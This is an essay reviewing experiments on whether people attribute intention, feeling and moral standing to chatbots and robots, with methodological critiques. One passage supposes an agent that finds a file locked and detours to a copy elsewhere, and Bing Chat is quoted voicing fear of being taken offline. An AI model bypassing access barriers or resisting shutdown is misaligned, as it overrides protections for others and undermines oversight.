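Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow, 2012) found that hurried participants were no more likely to call ambiguous acts intentional. Participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional acts, the opposite of what we would expect if people assumed by default that acts are intentional. Eisenkoeck calls this study a partial replication, because time pressure did raise intention judgements across the two kinds of ambiguous sentence combined, and notes that its sample was small. Her own online replication, with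 294 people, succeeded. The hurried group judged 32 per cent of the usually accidental acts to be intentional, compared with 27 per cent in the other group.

Her other results suggest a simpler explanation, that hurried people make more mistakes. Time pressure raised "on purpose" answers for clearly accidental acts from 5 to 12 per cent and lowered them for clearly deliberate acts from 96 to 91 per cent. For acts that are usually deliberate, they fell from 73 to 68 per cent, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. All four averages moved towards 50 per cent, as they would if people sometimes guessed.

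Eisenkoeck then removed everyone who had got more than one of the clear cases wrong. The gap for usually accidental acts remained, at 28 per cent compared with 23, and the drop for usually deliberate acts disappeared. This is evidence that guessing is not the whole explanation. However, the exclusion removed 41 per cent of the hurried group and 21 per cent of the other, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in more than how long they had to answer. *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* identifies the same difficulty in tests of whether hurried people favour explanations in terms of purpose, where the effect of time pressure came from a greater readiness to accept false explanations.

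Another way to prevent careful thought is to keep people's memory busy. In *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024) showed people videos of a finger strapped to a key. They told participants that either the person was pressing the key or a hidden mechanism was pulling the finger down, but in every video it was the mechanism. While watching, some participants had to remember six digits, some one digit and some none.

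People chose "intentional" in about 62 per cent of trials in a laboratory experiment and 61 per cent online. Finger movements on a keyboard are usually intentional, so this is as much a reasonable guess as a bias. The number of digits people had to remember made no significant difference. The online averages rose slightly with load, from 59 to 63 per cent, but those 323 participants could have written the digits down, and even the six-digit group got most of the memory questions right. In the laboratory, the six-digit group clearly struggled to remember the digits, yet it averaged 61.9 per cent, almost the same as the 61.6 per cent of those with nothing to remember. With only 14 people in each group, that experiment could have missed a modest effect. Eisenkoeck and colleagues conclude that the theory that people assume intention by default needs revision.

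Grammar may account for some of the original effect. Strickland, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Syntax and intentionality*, found that time pressure made people more likely to judge the grammatical subject of a sentence as acting intentionally, but less likely to judge the object that way. A hurried reader may therefore infer intent from the headline "The chatbot misled her", where the chatbot is the subject, but not from "She misunderstood the chatbot", where it is the object.

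Blame can also shape the judgement of intention, though one might expect the reverse. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a project for profit and says that he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the project damaged the environment, most said that he harmed it intentionally, but when the project improved it, few said that he helped it intentionally. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that judgements of responsibility were associated with judgements of intention for both harm and help, though anger did not explain the pattern. In *The Dual Process model*, combining time pressure with a second task made people less likely to call good side effects intentional but did not change their judgements of bad ones. Ratings for bad side effects may have stayed the same only because they were already near the top of the scale. But ratings for good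 side effects fell, whereas a general default of "on purpose" should have raised them.

*Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* sets out the opposing view, that people judge intention systematically and consider things like motive and whether someone was forced to act. The experiments on time pressure and memory don't rule this out. They support only a small effect of time pressure on responses to some sentences about people, which is weak evidence that anyone automatically attributes intention to a machine.

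### Left out by a computer

The best-known evidence that people react to machines as they do to people comes from an online ball-tossing game called Cyberball. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) arranged for the other players to stop throwing the ball to the participant. Participants who were left out reported a weaker sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence, and telling them that a computer controlled the other players did not reduce the effect. In a second experiment, being left out still hurt participants who had learned that the other players, human or computer, were following a script.

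The questions that showed the effect asked how participants felt about themselves, not whether the computer had meant to exclude them, so the answers don't establish that participants thought, at some level, that the computer was snubbing them. An automatic door that opens for everyone ahead of you and stays shut when you arrive can make you feel foolish, even if you don't think it meant to shut you out. Learning that the others were following a script also didn't ease the hurt, as it should have if the hurt depended on thinking that they had chosen to leave someone out. Hurt feelings are therefore a poor sign that people attribute intention. The results fit a reaction to exclusion itself, which may well be automatic and may begin before people consider who excluded them or why.

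### Robots, lies and blame

To find out whether people attribute intention to a machine, Marchesi and colleagues showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo sequences of iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, doing things such as grasping and pointing. Each sequence came with a mechanical explanation, for example in terms of calibration, and a mental one, for example in terms of curiosity. Participants moved a slider between the two, from 0 for fully mechanical to 100 for fully mental, and the average was 41.

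The researchers report that this is significantly different from 0, but almost any use of the mental explanations would have produced that result. The range is more informative, since one sequence averaged 10 and another 78, even though both showed the same robot with the same facial expression. Answers also tended to cluster towards the ends of the scale. Of the 89 people who had no familiarity with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones.

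Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between scenes with people in them and scenes without, but their analysis looked at which answers varied together and didn't compare the averages. In their published scores, the 13 scenes in which iCub interacted with people averaged 50, while the other 21 averaged 35. This is only a hint that interaction is a cue to intention, because the scenes also differed in other ways and each had its own pair of explanations.

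The study had no human comparison, because explaining a person's behaviour by the calibration of motors sounds absurd. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) compared people's explanations of human and robot behaviour, using pictures and descriptions of each doing things like baking a cake. According to Marchesi and colleagues, people explained both in terms of mental causes to a similar degree but were less confident about the robot. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, however, describes a brain-imaging experiment with a human, a robot and a computer program as partners, in which only the human engaged the brain areas that people use to think about other minds. People can evidently describe a robot as wanting or trying to do something without engaging those areas as they would for a person.

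Lying seems to demand more than that language, since a lie is usually a false statement made to deceive. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave people written scenarios in which a human or a robot said something deceptive. Participants were willing to say that the robot intended to deceive, and they were about as ready to call its statement a lie, and to blame it, as they were with the human. This is the clearest sign that people will go from "it said something false" to "it did wrong on purpose". But a written scenario can state facts that a real user would have to guess. Someone who gets a false answer from a chatbot can't tell from the screen whether the program withheld the right answer or simply made a mistake.

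Joo examined how people assign blame when humans are also involved. In the first of three studies, 180 participants read about wrongs based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among those involved. The AI received about 8 per cent on average, the programmer 40, the company 35 and the government 17. Participants who saw more mind in the AI assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company.

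The other two studies were experiments. In one, some of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog, while others read about an unnamed program. Tay received more blame than the unnamed program (3.0 compared with 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7). Participants rated each party separately this time, and those who read about Tay also blamed the company slightly more (6.0 compared with 5.6), though that difference was not significant.

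The shift of blame away from the company appeared only in the last experiment, in which participants again divided up 100 per cent of the blame. The 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was Tony, a fun-loving guitar player, it received an average of 10.2 per cent of the blame, compared with 5.8 per cent when it had no name. The company received 23.2 per cent, compared with 29.5 per cent. The share given to the programmer who had built the AI did not show a similar drop.

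These differences are fragile. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and so halve the p-value when the result goes the predicted way. The p-values were .04 for the AI and .045 for the company. Two-tailed tests would have given about .08 and .09, above the usual threshold of .05. Joo had predicted that blame would shift away from someone but not from whom, and the experiment compared shares for four other parties, which made it more likely that a difference would appear by chance. Because the shares had to add up to 100, a larger share for the AI also meant a smaller share for at least one other party.

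Another problem is that participants were told Tony had situational awareness and could make intentional decisions, so they did not have to infer intention from anything he did. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that people blame an AI somewhat more after reading that it acts intentionally and has a personality. It did not test whether the AI's behaviour would have led them to believe that it acts intentionally.

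Behaviour may matter more with programs that work through long tasks, which none of these experiments with machines showed to participants. Such a program might find a file locked, look for a copy elsewhere and carry on. This is another detour round a barrier, and the program might make dozens of them in an afternoon. Each one makes it more useful to predict the program by its goal. Someone who learns that the file was private may then say that the program broke in on purpose. But the program would have taken the same detour whether it had registered that the lock was there to protect somebody or had treated it as an ordinary error message.

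## From conversation to feeling

People credit chatbots with intelligence far more readily than with feeling. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) asked 410 US adults in the summer of 2024 to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The ten related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, averaged 59, while the ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear, averaged 12. If the woman with the chatbot comes to believe that it really is worried about her, its competence alone probably didn't persuade her.

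The same participants took a quiz that asked which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a second answer, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their own. This advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right only 62 per cent of the time. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often. After controlling for intelligence ratings, those who rated it higher for experience took the advice slightly less often.

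The people who attribute feelings to ChatGPT are not simply the ones it impresses most. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional adviser to be volatile or biased. The findings are only correlations, though, and feelings don't help with questions about population figures, whereas someone asking how to comfort a frightened sister might prefer advice from a source she thinks can feel. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take more of its advice.

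### What "some possibility" of consciousness means

Participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness on a single question, from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Colombatto and colleagues report that 57 per cent chose a number above 1 and so attributed some possibility of consciousness to it. But the median rating was 6, so at least half the participants chose 6 or lower.

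Someone who gives a rating of 6 could be accepting a small chance that the system has experiences without believing that it does, just as someone who buys fire insurance accepts that her house might burn down without believing that it will. The rating could also express a faint kind of experience, or a reluctance to sound certain about anything to do with consciousness. The scale doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

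Colombatto and Fleming had asked 300 US residents the same question in July 2023. A third of them chose the lowest rating, compared with 43 per cent in 2024, and the average was 25.6 out of 100, compared with 21.5. The University of Waterloo announced the 2023 survey under a headline to the effect that most people think AI is conscious, but an average of about 26 hardly supports that. The lower ratings in 2024 may not reflect a change in opinion, because the researchers suspect that the two samples differed. Both surveys are best treated as a dated baseline, since they asked about much weaker versions of ChatGPT than the current ones.

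If "some" consciousness is defined loosely enough, almost anything qualifies. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, cites a survey by Scott and colleagues in which most users attributed at least some degree of consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner, though presumably they did not believe this firmly. Comșa also cites a survey by Anthis and colleagues in which about 20 per cent of US adults judged that sentient AI already exists. That share is much smaller than 57 per cent, and the judgement is closer to what most readers would understand by believing that an AI is conscious.

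### Self-reflection, emotion and facts

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, looked for features of a chatbot's writing that make the chatbot seem conscious. They generated 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, and selected 99 passages. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotionality, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and the expression of a distinct point of view. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated each one from 1 to 5 for how conscious the AI seemed.

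Because everyone rated every passage, Kang and colleagues could run a separate regression for each respondent to estimate how that person's ratings changed with each feature when the other seven stayed the same. The features predicted the ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 respondents. Among those 82, self-reflection raised the ratings of 39 people and emotionality those of 35. Displayed knowledge was the main feature that lowered ratings, and its effect was significant for 39 people.

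Empathy made little difference, which may be the most useful result for understanding this step. Kang and colleagues scored a passage high on empathy if it showed an understanding of other people's feelings, and high on emotionality if it expressed the speaker's own feelings. In the chatbot's reply to the woman, "Waiting can be worse than knowing" would count mainly as empathy and "I am worried about you" as emotionality. The first suggests that the chatbot understands distress, but respondents seem to have treated that as separate from whether it can feel distress.

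Even the most common cues detectably affected fewer than half of the 82, or about a third of all respondents, although some people may have responded too weakly for 99 ratings to show it. Kang and colleagues also sorted the 82 into seven groups with similar response patterns. In four groups, the main influence was a feature that raised ratings: unexpectedness, self-reflection, a distinct point of view or emotionality. A fifth group reacted mainly against displays of knowledge. Fluency lowered ratings in one of the remaining groups and raised them in the other, so polished writing may make an AI seem conscious to some readers and machine-like to others.

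The study measured these features without manipulating them, so it can't establish that they caused the ratings. Respondents may have reacted to a passage's subject, since passages in which Claude reflects on itself are likely to be about minds and feelings, and passages full of facts are more likely to be about history or chemistry. The regressions can separate the features only if the features vary independently. Kang and colleagues checked this with the variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other features predict a given one. They accepted any value below 10, which allows the other seven features to predict up to 90 per cent of the variation in the eighth.

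The scoring method also allowed large disagreements to go undiscussed. The three researchers sought consensus only when their scores differed by more than 4 points, which can't happen on a scale from 1 to 5. If they meant 4 points or more, one researcher could still have scored a passage 1 for emotionality and another scored it 4 without any discussion. The team then used the middle of the three scores.

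After the last passage, respondents judged how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus had subjective consciousness. Kang and colleagues emphasise that more than 90 per cent chose at least 2 out of 5, which again means "some possibility". Only 57 of the 123, or 46 per cent, chose 4 or 5. That is still high, but it may partly reflect the task, since they had just searched 99 passages for signs of consciousness, some of them about Claude's inner life.

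### "I", and a voice to say it in

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of wording in 395 replies that someone had described as humanlike or harmful. The replies came from chatbots and similar programs. One type, the expression of vulnerability, suggests that the program could get hurt. For instance, Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote about the chance that the company would take it offline, "I hope they won't. I fear they will." Another reply, from Google's Gemini, was "Yes, I absolutely experience qualia when I eat pizza!" ("Qualia" means what experiences feel like from the inside.) Gemini's claim isn't credible, because it has never eaten pizza.

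The collection shows how varied this language is, but not how much each type affects readers, because DeVrio and colleagues chose replies that had already provoked a reaction. To isolate the effect of a word, researchers have to change it and keep the rest of the reply the same. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) did this with the pronoun "I". Their 2,165 US participants used a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered either in text alone or in text and speech.

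Speech made people anthropomorphise the system more. The pronoun "I" made the system's information seem more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the situations tested. Accuracy is a matter of competence, so this effect is not evidence that "I" makes a system seem able to feel. Nearly every chatbot says "I", so people may have stopped noticing it.

Voice appears to be a stronger cue. In *Mistaking minds and machines*, Schroeder and Epley (2016) ran four experiments in which people either read or heard some words, then judged whether a human or a computer had created them. Listeners were more likely than readers to say that a human had. A silent, subtitled video of a person performing the words did not have this effect, and neither did a voice without natural variation in pace and intonation.

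Schroeder and Epley attribute the effect to these variations, which they think convey thinking and feeling as they happen. A speaker who slows down before bad news sounds as if the news matters to her. But the participants were guessing who had created the words, not judging whether a known machine has feelings. A listener could decide that a human wrote the script just because the voice sounded human. Modern synthetic voices also pause and vary their pitch, so these features are now much weaker evidence of a human speaker.

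### What a model says about itself

If people respond to expressed emotion, they may also respond when a model claims to be conscious. Such claims have impressed at least one person with technical expertise, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine. In 2022 he said that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, apparently because it could discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. DeVrio and colleagues quote one of LaMDA's replies, "I think I am human at my core." *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* recounts that both Google and the scientific community rejected Lemoine's claim.

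Many current models deny being conscious. When asked in March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash answered that it had no "self" behind the screen and no feelings. Comșa thinks it highly likely that such answers come from post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a model responds, rather than from genuine self-assessment. A claim to be conscious would not be much better evidence, because models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people describe their own experiences.

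Some readers may believe a denial, as they would a product manual. Others may assume that the company dictated it, and either ignore it or wonder what the company is hiding. The denial also comes in the first person and often in friendly, fluent prose. Comșa notes the apparent paradox of using "I" to claim that there is no self, and the "I" may influence some readers more than the claim does.

Experiments that vary only what a model says about its own consciousness seem rare. Kang and colleagues used replies largely as Claude had written them. The experiments with the invented assistant Corion varied whether it was sentient, but participants learned this from a description they had no reason to doubt. A direct test could give people the chatbot's reply to the woman with one of three endings: "I am worried about you", "I can't worry about you", or no comment on the subject. Without the third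 version, a difference between the first two could mean that the claim led people to attribute more feeling to the chatbot, that the denial led them to attribute less, or both.

### Quick reactions and slow denials

Someone might deny that a chatbot feels anything and still have a momentary sense that it does. *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (Arico, Fiala and colleagues, 2011) explains such reactions with the AGENCY model. According to the model, a few simple features, such as eyes, distinctive movement and interactive behaviour, lead people to class something as an agent, in a minimal sense that could include an ant. This automatically disposes them to attribute conscious states to it, such as pain or anger. A written chatbot has no eyes and doesn't move, but it does interact.

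People can override a disposition if they know better, so Arico and colleagues needed a way to detect attributions that people were inclined to make but didn't. They showed participants things including insects, plants, vehicles and moving natural objects, and asked for quick answers about whether each could feel pain, happiness or anger. If an insect's features incline a participant to say "yes" but her beliefs incline her to say "no", she should need time to resolve the conflict. Nothing about a lorry inclines her to say "yes", so she should be able to reject it at once. A slow "no" would therefore suggest that she had been inclined to say "yes".

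Participants attributed conscious states to insects more often than to the other things, and they were slower to deny them to insects than to vehicles or moving natural objects. But Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, report that participants were also slower to deny them to plants. This fits poorly with the AGENCY model, because plants don't have eyes, rarely move noticeably and don't interact much. Plants and insects are both alive, and that may have been enough to make people hesitate.

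Slow denials show that a question was hard, but not why. People take longer to reject "a bat is a bird" than "a chair is a bird" because bats have more in common with birds, and this needn't mean that they feel any urge to call a bat a bird. Insects likewise resemble animals that do feel pain, and some participants may have been unsure whether insects do too. To support the AGENCY model, researchers would need to add or remove one cue, such as a pair of eyes, and show that the cue slowed denials of feeling more than it slowed denials of other properties.

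### What people say when they have time to think

In surveys without time pressure, people often don't attribute feelings to things they readily credit with other mental states. In *Intuitions about Consciousness*, Knobe and Prinz (2008) asked people how natural sentences about a company sounded. Participants found it natural to say that the company believed or intended something, but odd to say that it was experiencing great joy. Sytsma and Machery (2010) asked about Jimmy, a simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. People with little or no training in philosophy tended to agree that Jimmy saw red when he picked out a red box, but to deny that he could feel pain. In a later study, participants gave the same kinds of answers whether or not Jimmy had a monitor showing a face with changing expressions.

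A face is one of the cues that should trigger the AGENCY response, so this looks like evidence against the model. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, argues that it is compatible with the model, because the model describes a fast, automatic process, while an unhurried survey records a judgement that people have had time to correct. That is a fair reply, but it makes the model hard to test with surveys, since people who say that Jimmy feels pain can be described as following the disposition and people who deny it as overriding it.

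Fiala, Arico and Nichols reasoned that people in our culture assume robots don't have minds, so anyone who stopped to think and overrode a fast response should also refuse to say that Jimmy sees. They gave participants a list of statements about a robot or a human student who had picked out a green box, and asked which seemed right. Only 28 per cent chose "Jimmy saw green" for the robot, compared with 57 per cent who chose "Timmy saw green" for the student. But only half agreed that Timmy had "detected green", even though he had just found the green box, so something about the list evidently discouraged people from choosing correct answers.

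Sytsma repeated the study with changes to the list. With nearly the original wording, 42 per cent said that Jimmy saw the colour. The share rose to just over half when all the statements mentioned a box ("saw the blue box"), and rose again when Sytsma moved "saw" to the top of the list. When Sytsma removed "detected", a clear majority of those asked about Jimmy said that he saw the box, although they could have said only that he had located or identified it.

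People who have time to think therefore don't seem to apply a general rule that robots have no minds. They accept that a robot can see but deny that it can suffer, which resembles the gap between intelligence and experience in the ratings of ChatGPT. They also don't assume that anything that behaves like a person must be conscious. In an experiment described in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, 68 of the 94 participants who read about a humanoid that lacked consciousness found it conceivable. Participants also attributed much more free will to a conscious humanoid than to a nonconscious one. Similarly, people rated Corion more autonomous when they read that it was sentient.

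### Knowing how it works

The philosopher Leibniz imagined walking inside a human body enlarged to the size of a mill and finding parts that push against each other, but nothing that explains perception. Most readers share the intuition that machinery like this couldn't feel anything. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, argues that the description itself produces this intuition. When people can explain behaviour by the action of parts, they don't need to explain it by goals, so they don't see an agent. According to the AGENCY model, they are then not inclined to see a conscious being. Adleberg concludes that such intuitions are poor evidence about consciousness, because describing a system differently doesn't change whether it is conscious.

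This conclusion is right when only the wording changes. A surgeon could describe any reader of the mill story as a collection of parts, and the reader would still feel things. But a mechanical description may also provide relevant information. Someone who learns how ELIZA produced its questions has a good reason, as well as a psychological push, to stop thinking that it cared about her.

Björnsson and Shepherd tested a related idea in three online experiments. Participants read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a person. Its inner mechanisms were deterministic in one version, so the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour, and indeterministic in the other, so its response to them could vary. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the humanoid had a conscious mental life.

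In the first experiment the deterministic humanoid averaged 2.5 and the indeterministic one 4.2. The difference could have arisen because the question mentioned conscious decisions, which people may think determinism rules out. The second experiment asked only about seeing colours and experiencing emotions, and the averages were 2.7 and 4.0. In the third, which also asked about free will, moral responsibility and other kinds of agency, they were 3.1 and 3.7. The indeterministic humanoid scored higher each time, although the difference was much smaller in the third experiment.

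The third experiment also suggested how determinism might have this effect. Determinism lowered ratings of free will and deliberation more than ratings of consciousness, and in the best-fitting statistical models, it affected consciousness ratings through judgements like these. Björnsson and Shepherd regard this as support for a link between agency and consciousness, but acknowledge that participants may have found the questions hard to tell apart. If so, the models are little help in identifying which aspect of agency matters.

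These experiments don't establish that a mechanical explanation makes something seem less conscious, because every version mentioned mechanisms. The versions differed in whether the mechanisms allowed the humanoid to respond in more than one way. A machine that always repeats itself may sound like a wind-up toy, and participants may have reacted to that. The first and third experiments also varied whether scientists who understood the mechanisms could predict and control the humanoid. This had no significant effect on attributed consciousness, although people might be expected to find a controllable machine more mechanical.

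Researchers could easily test the idea on chatbots by giving some readers an explanation of how a model produces each word and others an equally long text about something else. Kang and colleagues provide only indirect evidence, which goes against the idea. Respondents who said they knew more about how language models work rated Claude as more likely to be conscious. That correlation may reflect who chooses to learn about chatbots and use them, and respondents' knowledge was self-reported. It still suggests that teaching people how a chatbot works may not stop them from thinking that it feels.

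### Politeness towards computers

Some of the most famous evidence that people react socially to machines doesn't involve beliefs about feelings. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people applied social rules to ordinary computers. In one of them, people completed a session with a computer and then evaluated its performance. They rated it more favourably when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on a different computer or on paper, just as people give a kinder assessment to a colleague who asks for it directly.

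Nass and Moon argued that the situation triggered a familiar social habit, which participants followed without thinking about what they were dealing with. They rejected the natural interpretation that participants were sparing the computer's feelings, partly because participants said they would not be polite to a computer and did not think it appropriate. If Nass and Moon were right, people could be polite automatically, even if they attribute no feelings to the machine. Their politeness would then be poor evidence for the AGENCY model, which is about a disposition to attribute conscious states.

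The habit may also have disappeared, at least with this kind of machine. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the original study and found that people no longer treated the computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that people may react this way only to new technology. The replication can't confirm that explanation, because the original result might have been a fluke, or people might have changed in some other way since the 1990s. A study could test it by following the same chatbot users over several years. If the explanation is right, users should become less polite in their evaluations as they get used to chatbots, even if the chatbots keep saying that they are worried about the users.

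## From feeling to moral standing

Someone can believe that a chatbot worries about her without having decided whether she could wrong it. Suppose the sister's results are bad, and the next morning the woman swears at the chatbot for keeping her up. She might feel that she owes it an apology, or she might think that it felt hurt but that this doesn't matter.

The simplest account of this step is that people care about whatever they think can suffer. This is usually how they explain themselves. They say, for example, that kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog. The account also fits the 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, in which respondents were more reluctant to harm the characters they rated higher in experience.

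That correlation is weaker support than it seems. It covers only 13 characters, and the baby and the dog differ from the robot and the dead woman in much more than their capacity to feel. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) point out in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* that it is also unclear what respondents took "harm" to mean for a character that can't feel pain. And a pattern across such different characters may not hold among chatbots. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) note in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that people see AI systems as differing fairly little in mind and moral status, compared with the range from rocks to humans.

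*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which 767 members of the public rated how much various capacities contribute to deserving moral consideration, defined as mattering for one's own sake. Forty-four per cent said that emotions contribute "a great deal", and 25 per cent said the same of intelligence. Among 525 AI researchers, only 14 per cent said that intelligence contributes a great deal, and 31 per cent said that it contributes nothing.

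The simple account predicts the gap between emotions and intelligence. But 39 per cent of the public also said "a great deal" for free will, the same share as for experiences that feel good or bad. Free will has more to do with choosing than with suffering, so many people's stated principles seem to include something besides the capacity to suffer.

### Agency, danger and company

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) cites Sytsma and Machery's (2012) finding that people thought it more wrong to harm more intelligent extraterrestrials. This suggests that agency can give something moral standing too. The results for robots are mixed. Ladak and colleagues cite one study in which a robot gained moral standing when the researchers described it as able to feel, but not when they described it as able to think and reflect. In another study they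 cite, people told to destroy a robot did less damage to an intelligent one, although they may simply have thought it looked expensive.

Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) proposed that seeing a being as harmful can lead people to deny it moral standing. Someone might accept that a venomous snake feels pain and still care very little about what happens to it. If they are right, convincing people that an AI can feel won't necessarily make them care about it, because they may also see a machine with feelings as more dangerous.

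Relationships could also affect moral standing, whatever people believe about minds. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) discusses two philosophers who take this view. Gunkel argues that moral status arises from how we respond to others in actual encounters rather than from their properties. Coeckelbergh gives machines an indirect status, based on their value to the people who relate to them. For example, a widow may want others to respect her husband's watch without thinking that the watch has interests.

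Both philosophers are arguing about what ought to ground moral status, but their view suggests that people will in fact attribute more moral standing to a machine after interacting with it. Lima and colleagues tested this with AI-generated paintings, in experiments with 140 and 263 participants. Viewing the paintings had no significant effect on the moral standing participants attributed to the system that made them. But looking at a machine's pictures is a limited way of relating to it, and a fairer test would study people who have talked regularly with a companion app for a year.

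### Describing an AI as autonomous or sentient

To find out whether attributing feeling to an AI produces moral concern, researchers need to change the attribution and see whether the concern changes. Pauketat and colleagues did this in their experiments with the invented assistant Corion. They gave participants a description of Corion, then asked about its mind, the moral treatment of AIs and the threat AIs pose. The moral questions included whether robots and AIs deserve respect and whether fairness applies to them.

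In the experiment that varied only sentience, the sentient Corion felt "intense pleasure" at a cool breeze, while the other version had no sensations or moods. Reading about the sentient version raised ratings of Corion's mind by about 45 points out of 100, but raised agreement that fairness applies to AIs by only about 0.4 on a 7-point scale. Agreement with the statements about respect and damage rose by about 0.3, which was not quite statistically significant.

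The questions about mind were about Corion, while the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general. A participant could decide that Corion deserves better treatment without changing her view of other machines, and her answers wouldn't reflect that. The small effect therefore doesn't show that people hardly care about the feelings they readily attribute to a machine. We also can't use it to judge how strongly attributing feelings to a machine leads people to grant that same machine moral standing.

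In the experiment that varied only autonomy, autonomy also raised the two measures of moral consideration, by about 0.6 and 0.5, slightly more than sentience did in its own experiment. But participants also rated the autonomous Corion as more able to feel, which might explain the increase. Two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, therefore varied autonomy and sentience independently, so some participants read about a Corion that was described as setting its own goals but feeling nothing.

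That version still led to better ratings for the moral treatment of AIs than the Corion with neither capacity. This is good evidence that agency can raise moral consideration with little contribution from feeling, and it counts against the simple account. In the largest experiment, describing Corion as both autonomous and sentient did not reliably raise moral consideration more than describing it as only one of the two, perhaps because a single sign that Corion was more than a tool was enough. Some of the wording may also have favoured autonomy, because one statement condemned damaging robots "without their consent", and it is easier to imagine asking a machine for consent if it makes its own decisions.

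Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did. Their two larger experiments support this, but the difference was small. Sentience accounted for 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in the moral measures, and autonomy for 1 or 2 per cent. A combined analysis of all four experiments also found larger effects for sentience, but it averaged over seven outcomes, including perceived mind, on which sentience had a far larger effect than autonomy.

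No version left Corion's capacities unspecified. Every comparison was with a Corion described as lacking them, so part of each effect may come from the denial. For example, someone who reads that an assistant can never turn itself on may think less of it than she would of an ordinary chatbot.

The experimental results on threat fit poorly with the view that perceived danger removes moral standing. Autonomy made AIs seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, yet it also raised moral consideration. Sentience made AIs seem more harmful in only one of the three experiments that varied it. However, a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, found that people who saw AI as more threatening attributed less mind to language models and showed less concern for how people treat AIs, as Piazza, Landy and Goodwin would expect.

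These findings are compatible because the survey compared people who already held different views, while the experiments changed what people read. Someone who dislikes AI may find it both dangerous and mindless without either belief causing the other. Neither the survey nor the experiments measured quite what the harmfulness account is about. Participants rated whether AIs may harm people, and someone can believe that AIs, like pesticides, may do so without thinking they have a vicious character.

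### Which AI would be worse to harm

Ladak and colleagues compared 11 features of AIs at once using a conjoint experiment, a method common in marketing that breaks a product into features and varies them all at random. Each of the 1,163 US participants saw 13 pairs of AIs and, for each pair, compared how wrong it would be to harm each one. The researchers picked seven of the features at random for each participant, then randomly assigned a level to every feature. An AI might, for example, express emotions "to a great extent", have no physical body and cooperate "somewhat".

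Random assignment lets the researchers separate the effects of the features. Human-like bodies were about as common among the AIs that expressed a lot of emotion as among those that expressed none, and the same goes for every other feature. If participants chose the emotional AIs more often, emotion expression must have made the difference. The average marginal component effect is the estimated change in how often people chose an AI when one feature changed and the rest varied at random.

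| Feature | Comparison | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | Great extent, not at all | +24 |
| Expresses emotions | Great extent, not at all | +22 |
| Recognises emotions | Great extent, not at all | +18 |
| Cooperates with humans | Great extent, not at all | +18 |
| Body | Human-like, none | +16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | Great extent, not at all | +12 |
| Uses human language | Great extent, not at all | +11 |
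| Autonomy | Great extent, not at all | +11 |
| Complex program | Great extent, not at all | +9 |
| Intelligence | Great extent, somewhat | +8 |
| Purpose | Entertainment, companionship | −12 |

Emotion expression's high rank fits the simple account, but the top of the list does not, because an AI can act on moral judgements without feeling anything. Trying to avoid damage, perhaps the nearest thing on the list to a sign of pain, had only about half as large an effect. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people often see AIs as threatening and may grant them the most consideration only if their intentions seem good, which would be the harmfulness account in reverse. Participants may also have thought that a machine that treats others well has earned decent treatment, even if they had never seen it as a threat.

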